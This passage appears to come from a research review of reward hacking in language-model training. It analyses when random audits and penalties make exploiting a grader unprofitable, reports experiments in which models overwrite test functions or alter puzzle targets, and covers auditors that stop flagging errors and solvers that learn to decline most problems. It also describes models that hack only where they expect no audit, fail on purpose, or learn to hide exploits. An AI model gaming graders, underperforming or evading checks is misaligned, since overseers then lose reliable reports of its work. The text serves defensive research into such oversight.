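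A model can therefore learn to hack even when its grader makes no errors. A grader that judges outcomes perfectly still rewards whatever reasoning and habits accompany a correct outcome, including some that lead to exploits elsewhere. Unlike the selection argument, though, the perfect-labels result doesn't explain why an exploit would keep growing when it competes with honest work. One commenter suggested continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, while still removing every hack, to see whether the habit lasts. Nobody has reported the result.

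## Can random audits make exploitation unprofitable?

An audit is a second, more accurate judgement of an episode, such as a full test suite or an expert's review. Audits take too many resources to run on every episode, but auditing a random sample can still change which behaviour earns the most reward on average if the penalty for a caught exploit is large enough.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the ordinary grader pays g for an exploit, and honest work on the same task earns h on average. An audit happens with probability q and catches the exploit with probability d. The model then scores −P instead of g. On average, the exploit earns

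(1 − qd) × g − qd × P = g − qd(g + P)

Honest work earns more when

qd > (g − h) / (g + P)

The table gives the audit rate that developers have to exceed when g = 1.

| Score for a caught exploit | Honest work earns 0.4, audits catch every exploit | Honest work earns 0.4, audits catch half | Honest work earns nothing, audits catch every exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |
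| −1 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| −5 | 10% | 20% | 17% |

Giving a caught exploit a score of 0 only takes its reward away. On a task that honest work can't pass, the exploit and honest work then both score 0, even if developers audit every episode.

A model can try to solve a programming problem and also replace the test function in case its solution is wrong. If the solution is right, the model passes an audit that checks only whether the program works. If the solution is wrong, the replacement earns 1 − qd(1 + P) on average, while an honest failure earns 0. Adding the exploit therefore increases the expected reward at any audit rate below the threshold in the last column, however often the model solves the problem. Developers can restore the lower thresholds by penalising the attempt to exploit even when the program is correct.

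### Wrongful convictions

Audits can also wrongly penalize correct solutions. If an audit does this with probability f, a correct solution earns 1 − qf(1 + P) on average. In this table, developers audit 10% of passing attempts, audits catch every exploit and wrongly penalize 5% of the correct solutions they check, and honest work is correct 40% of the time.

| Penalty P | Exploit earns | A correct solution earns | Honest work earns on average |
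|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.970 | 0.388 |
| 20 | −1.100 | 0.895 | 0.358 |
| 100 | −9.100 | 0.495 | 0.198 |
| 200 | −19.100 | −0.005 | −0.002 |

False positives raise the threshold only slightly, from 10% to 10.2%. But once the exploit is unprofitable, a heavier penalty only reduces the reward for correct work. At a penalty of 200, a correct solution gets slightly less reward on average than a failed one, so the model does best by failing on purpose.

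Unusual work is harmed at lower penalties. If audits wrongly flag 20% of correct solutions in an unfamiliar style as exploits, correct solutions in that style earn nothing on average at a penalty of 49, and training steers the model towards whatever the auditor finds familiar. Developers could avoid this by setting the penalty just above the threshold, but the threshold depends on h and d, which they usually know only roughly.

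### Crime, audits and the paradox of penalties

The reasoning behind random audits comes from the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker argued that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI training and traces how economists developed it.

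Research on costly state verification, which Robert Townsend began in 1979, is about contracts in which one party knows the outcome and a second party can learn it only by paying for a check. Later researchers worked out when the second party does best to check at random, at a rate that depends on what the first party reports. Developers are in a similar position to the second party when a model submits work that looks finished.

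In the deterrence condition, developers set the audit rate and stick to it. Inspection games drop that assumption and let the inspector decide whether each inspection is worthwhile. Suppose an inspector gains 1 for catching a cheat, loses 0.2 for accusing an honest person and pays 0.1 for each inspection. If 25% of people cheat, an inspection brings in

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0

Inspectors inspect more when cheating rises above that level and stop when it falls below. Suppose also that a person gains 0.5 by cheating and loses 1 if caught. Cheating then breaks even when inspectors check half of all cases. If the loss is 5, it breaks even when they check 10%.

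In equilibrium, the fivefold penalty cuts inspections from 50% to 10% and leaves cheating at 25%. The heavier penalty deters people at first, so inspectors find less cheating and inspect less often, until cheating is worthwhile again. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this result, known as the paradox of penalties, in 1990. Reducing cheating in this model requires changing the inspector's payoffs, for instance by making inspections cheaper.

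According to Agarwal and colleagues, higher punishments did reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but offenders responded to them more than the equilibrium predicts.

The paradox disappears if developers write a fixed audit rate into the training code, because nobody then decides whether an audit is worthwhile. It can return if the auditor is a model that learns from rewards of its own, or if a company cuts its audit budget whenever audits stop finding anything.

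### How training differs from deterrence

Becker's offender has to know something about the risk of being caught to be deterred, but audits can work on a model in training that doesn't know they exist. Suppose the model uses an exploit ten times, scoring 1 each of the six times it goes uncaught and -1 each of the four times an audit catches it. The exploit's average score is 0.2. If honest work averages 0.4, the training updates make the exploit rarer.

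A model that acts from habit will behave the same whether developers announce audits or keep them secret. A reward-seeking model could respond to the announcement alone. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such models could adapt after very little training, because they mainly need to update their beliefs about what earns reward. Describing the new scoring in the prompt might even be enough, if developers have a record of describing rewards truthfully.

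Because GRPO scores attempts relative to one another, the effect of a penalty also depends on what else is in the group.

### Which attempts to audit, and what a caught hack should earn

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits in the LeetCode environment where a model can supply its own test function, and in *Countdown-Code*, where it can change a puzzle's target. The researchers took models that already hacked in about a quarter of their attempts, trained them for 40 more steps and sent some of the passing attempts to an accurate checker.

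In the LeetCode environment, a pass earns 3.5 and a well-formed failure earns 0.5. For a group of 16 attempts in which four hacks pass and twelve honest attempts fail, the table shows each attempt's score relative to the group's average after each of three responses.

| Response | Hack's reward | Hack relative to average | Failure relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3.5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
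| Audit, with the reward a failure would get | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit, with a penalty | −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

If caught hacks get the same reward as failures, all 16 attempts have the same score and the group produces no update, so training does nothing to discourage the hacks even though the audits found every one. The penalty of −2.5 is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, so it exactly reverses the original push.

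GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the group's scores, so a passing hack gets the strongest training signal when few other attempts pass. In a group of 16, the signal is 3.75 for a lone passing hack, 1.68 for each passing attempt when four pass, and 0.56 for each when twelve pass. Li and colleagues therefore used their limited audits on whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passing attempts, until they had checked a fixed share of all passes.

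The next table shows single runs in the LeetCode environment. Late hacking is the share of attempts in the last ten steps that were hacks.

| Attempts audited | Reward for a caught hack | Late hacking | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.40% | 0 |
| Eight random groups per step | same as a failure | 42.46% | 4,069 |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | same as a failure | 46.37% | 3,348 |
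| Every passing attempt | same as a failure | 3.12% | 5,161 |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | penalty | 0.04% | 1,779 |

The runs in the third and last rows used the same rule for choosing audits and differed only in the reward for a caught hack. The penalised run needed about half as many audits because hacking fell sharply, leaving fewer passes to check. Without the penalty, hacking spread into groups where most attempts passed, and the rule rarely selected those groups for audits.

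Even auditing every passing attempt did not reliably stop hacking without a penalty. In three later runs, the hacking rate late in training was still 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36%. Adding the penalty eliminated hacking in all three. The accurate checker approved correct programs that also replaced the test function, so those attempts kept earning full reward. Withholding reward from detected hacks is never enough to deter this strategy of solving the task and hacking the grader in the same attempt.

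Random audits did not prevent hacking, even with the penalty. At a budget of one third of all passes, auditing groups in random order left late hacking at 36–52% across three runs, and auditing single attempts at random left it at 46–56%. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first brought it close to zero within about ten steps, with roughly half as many audits. The failure of random audits at this budget fits the deterrence condition. If a failure scores 0, a pass scores 1 and the penalty is −1, adding an exploit to an honest attempt raises its expected reward at any audit rate below 50%.

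A much heavier penalty should have lowered the required rate, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which limits the penalty's effect. In a group where every passing attempt is a hack, auditing the whole group pushes against hacking equally hard for any penalty below the failure reward. Random whole-group audits therefore have to reach more than half of such groups, whatever the penalty. When Li and colleagues audited 40% of groups at random with a penalty of −11.5, hacking persisted in both runs. Auditing 40% of individual attempts with the same penalty worked much better.

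Heavier penalties also did not make up for too few audits. Prioritizing audits of the groups with the fewest passes worked when the budget covered 20% of passes but failed at 10%, where late hacking was 40.2% and 45.0% in two runs. A heavier penalty at 10% suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before it returned. Multiplying the audits' effect after the division by the spread did work at 10%, but in a single run.

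### What rare, heavy penalties cost

Developers can make the penalty heavier as audits become rarer, so that a hack's average score stays the same as if they had audited everything. In *Countdown-Code*, Li and colleagues audited 28% of passing attempts at random and lowered the score of a caught hack from −0.8 to −5.94. Hacking late in training stayed below 1%. But the models' solve rate on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes first.

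These audits made no mistakes, so mistaken penalties can't explain the loss. The average penalty can't explain it either, because auditing every pass gave results within about two points of the best method. The remaining difference is randomness, which gives a few attempts very large penalties and similar attempts none. Li and colleagues didn't identify which part of that randomness causes the loss.

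Li's team also tested a method from Moya and colleagues that leaves the ordinary reward unchanged and uses audits to compute a separate correction, which discourages errors the grader accepts. In theory, this makes accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common, as long as the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors. In the *Countdown-Code* test, hacking rose to 64.8%. This is weak evidence against the method, because the original version broke the model within one step and Li's team had to adapt it.

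The team sampled attempts by each run's starting model to estimate whether the updates would favour hacks on average after audits. The estimate matched whether hacking disappeared in 33 of 39 runs. The team recorded predictions in advance for only 16 of the 39 runs, and 13 were correct. However, a rule designed to improve the estimate further gave worse training results, so the estimate is better for judging whether an audit scheme will work than for choosing between schemes.

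All of this assumes a reliable checker. The models had three or four billion parameters, and nobody tested whether hacking returned after the 40 steps. The training also began once hacking was common. A rule that starts with the groups that pass least would probably miss an exploit that has spread to most attempts in a group, because that group would pass often.

### Training the auditor as well

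Agarwal and colleagues trained both sides of the inspection game. A solver, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answered programming problems or declined to answer. A second copy of the model, called the auditor, could stay silent or challenge an answer by writing one test that a correct program should pass and the submitted program should fail.

Under fixed rewards, the auditor eventually stopped challenging almost anything, and at one point in training it stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal's team attribute this to the paradox, since finding fewer errors gives an auditor less reason to look. That may be only part of the explanation, because the solver still got about 60% of the held-out problems wrong. The rewards also penalised false accusations and invalid tests much more than missed errors, which could have made silence the safer choice from the start.

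To solve this, the researchers changed the rewards during training. They wrote eight reward tables, some harsher on the solver and others more generous to an auditor that found errors. An automatic controller tried the tables in turn and favoured those that had recently led to the best results by the researchers' own scoring, which ranks correct answers first, then caught errors and declined answers, and undetected errors last.

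The solver submitted wrong answers on 28.6% of problems, down from 61.9%, while the share under the alternatives was about 60%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share was 56.75%, compared with 84.00% for a simple fixed reward.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, it got fewer problems right overall than the model trained with the simple reward. But the held-out problems it declined were mostly ones it would have gotten wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it failed 86%, compared with 58% of all problems.

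Each condition had only one training run. The study also reveals little about expensive audits, because the researchers ran the correct tests on every answer and used the results to set the rewards. It is mainly evidence that a learning auditor can fall silent and that changing its rewards can prevent this.

### Hidden reviews, appeals and confessions

Screening answers with a lightweight auditor can make better use of resource-intensive audits by a judge. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending the judge every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest, but they did not test this. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither the answering model nor the auditor sees it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so the auditor gains nothing by leaving errors unflagged.

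Suppose the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and the judge reviews every flagged answer plus 5% of the rest. The judge then reviews 62% of wrong answers and 14.5% of correct ones, or 24% of all answers if a fifth are wrong. But if the auditor never flags a particular exploit, the judge reviews it only 5% of the time. If honest work earns 0.4, the penalty would have to exceed 11 to make that exploit unprofitable, and rare, heavy penalties have the drawbacks described above.

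A more speculative, court-like design tries to reduce the need for exploits as well as catch them. A model that meets an impossible task or a broken grader can appeal. It attaches evidence, such as proof that a required file is missing, and states how likely it thinks the appeal is to succeed. The appeal could be graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the appeal fails, a model that claimed 90% confidence loses 0.81 and one that claimed 10% loses 0.01, so a model that exaggerates its chances lowers its expected score.

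In the deterrence condition, a successful appeal raises h, the reward for honest work. If honest work on an impossible task earns nothing and the penalty is 1, audits must cover more than half of the exploits to deter them. If an honest report earns 0.4, the threshold falls to 30%.

Rewarding a model for declining a task can teach it to decline too often. In one of Agarwal's side experiments, a solver trained without an auditor received a reward of 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. By the end of training, it declined 97.5% of the held-out problems. The appeal design therefore requires evidence that a separate judge can check. It also includes deliberately broken tasks to test whether the model appeals, though a model could learn to recognise these tasks.

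In this design, developers also ask the model to confess any exploits after each episode, an idea taken from work at OpenAI. The reward for an honest confession must not reinforce the actions that came before it, or the model would learn to cheat in order to have something to confess. The model also estimates whether the ordinary grader noticed the exploit, which could show developers where the grader is weak.

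A resource-intensive audit is triggered whenever the model's confession conflicts with the grader's verdict. When both indicate a clean episode, rare random audits are still needed because a successful exploit that the model doesn't confess would otherwise never be found. A hidden review of unflagged answers serves the same purpose. Both arrangements still depend on a final judge whose own errors nobody checks.

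### Audits the model can recognise

The deterrence condition has to hold in each situation the model can distinguish. Suppose developers audit 30% of episodes on average, but only half of the tasks have an expensive checker, so they audit 60% of episodes in that half and none in the other. A model that learns which tasks have a checker can work honestly on those and exploit the grader on the rest.

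If developers choose which episodes to audit at random after the model has finished, the model can't know in advance which ones they will check. But it may infer from the subject which kinds of task they are able to check. Programming problems often have full test suites, and nothing comparable exists for strategic advice.

Some models could probably use cues about whether they will be audited. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues studied kept or broke a promise mostly depending on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. If a model also considered the chance of an audit when judging what would be rewarded, audits would be effective only where it expected them.

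### Auditors that share the grader's mistakes

In the condition, d is the chance that an audit catches an exploit that has already fooled the ordinary grader. An auditor's average accuracy can be a very misleading estimate of d. Suppose two AI judges each make mistakes on 8% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, the second judge catches 92% of the errors that the first one misses. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three frontier judges, the second judge catches only about 40%, and the audit rate needed at a penalty of 1 rises from about 33% to about 74%.

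Training can make this worse because it discourages the exploits that audits catch and leaves those that fool both the grader and the auditor. As a result, d tends to be lower for the exploits that remain. Li and colleagues expect a checker with blind spots to push the model towards those blind spots. Developers would do better with an auditor that makes different mistakes from the grader, even if it is no more accurate on average. For example, a person could check what an AI judge approved.

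### Exploits too rare to be sampled

Audits can discourage only exploits that the model tries in training. If it uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts and developers audit one attempt in ten, they catch about one use in every 100,000 attempts, and the other nine uses earn full reward.

With a penalty of 10, those ten uses earn −0.1 each on average, so the exploit loses reward in the long run. But there is a 35% chance that audits miss all of the first ten uses, and the exploit may spread quickly in the meantime, since a lone success in a group gets a very strong training signal. Audits will usually catch up with a repeated exploit, because they find it more often as it becomes more common.

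Random audits protect much less against an exploit that has to succeed only once, such as gaining control of the system that records the scores. They also do nothing about exploits that the model never tried in training but would use in deployment.

### Tasks with no better judge

Developers can't replace an accurate auditor with cleverer analysis of the ordinary training data. Moya and colleagues show that the information available during training is, in general, not enough to detect the errors a grader accepts, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. If a wrong answer and a right one both pass, the reward doesn't distinguish them.

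The harder it is to check work on a task compared with producing it, the less likely it is that better judges will exist. Without them, d is close to f, and no penalty makes honest work the better choice. Redwood Research expects the problem to be worst for AI safety research and strategy, where a bad plan can look sound for a long time. It is milder for work on making models more capable, where experiments quickly show whether something works.

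Developers can sometimes wait and score the work once its consequences are known. They could also train on a chain of short-term forecasts, each predicting the next and the last predicting the eventual outcome. Redwood Research suggests such forecasts as one possibility, but warns that a model rewarded for long-term results might do more damage if it learned to game them, and might respond more to outsiders who promise it later rewards. It would therefore keep such forecasts to a minority of the incentives.

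### Honest work or predicting audits?

If audits are accurate, unpredictable and frequent enough, a policy that aims to satisfy the grader does the intended task, and its training record looks the same as that of a policy that aims to do the task. According to Redwood Research, such a model, when uncertain how its work will be checked, would predict which criteria someone might use and perform well on them. More varied audits widen the range of criteria it has to satisfy, which improves its work without changing its goal.

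Redwood Research considers this useful in its own right. Better scoring in areas such as safety research would push a model towards what developers want, even though it wouldn't make the model share their aims. The danger comes from repeatedly selecting against observed misbehaviour. A model that exploits its graders must also look good when developers inspect it, which may favour motives that are more patient and better hidden than the original ones.

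However, penalizing caught exploits doesn't always teach a model to conceal them. In the LeetCode experiments by Li and colleagues, models almost entirely stopped replacing the test function, even on new problems that they found hard, when audits covered either every passing attempt or the groups with the fewest passes. Those models could have kept replacing it without being penalized whenever their program was correct. The simplest explanation is that these small models lost a habit and had not worked out when an audit would penalize them.

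That makes the result encouraging for habits but uninformative about reward-seeking. None of these experiments changed what a model believed about its audits. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach one copy of an audited model that audits continue and another that they have stopped, then compare how often the two copies cheat.
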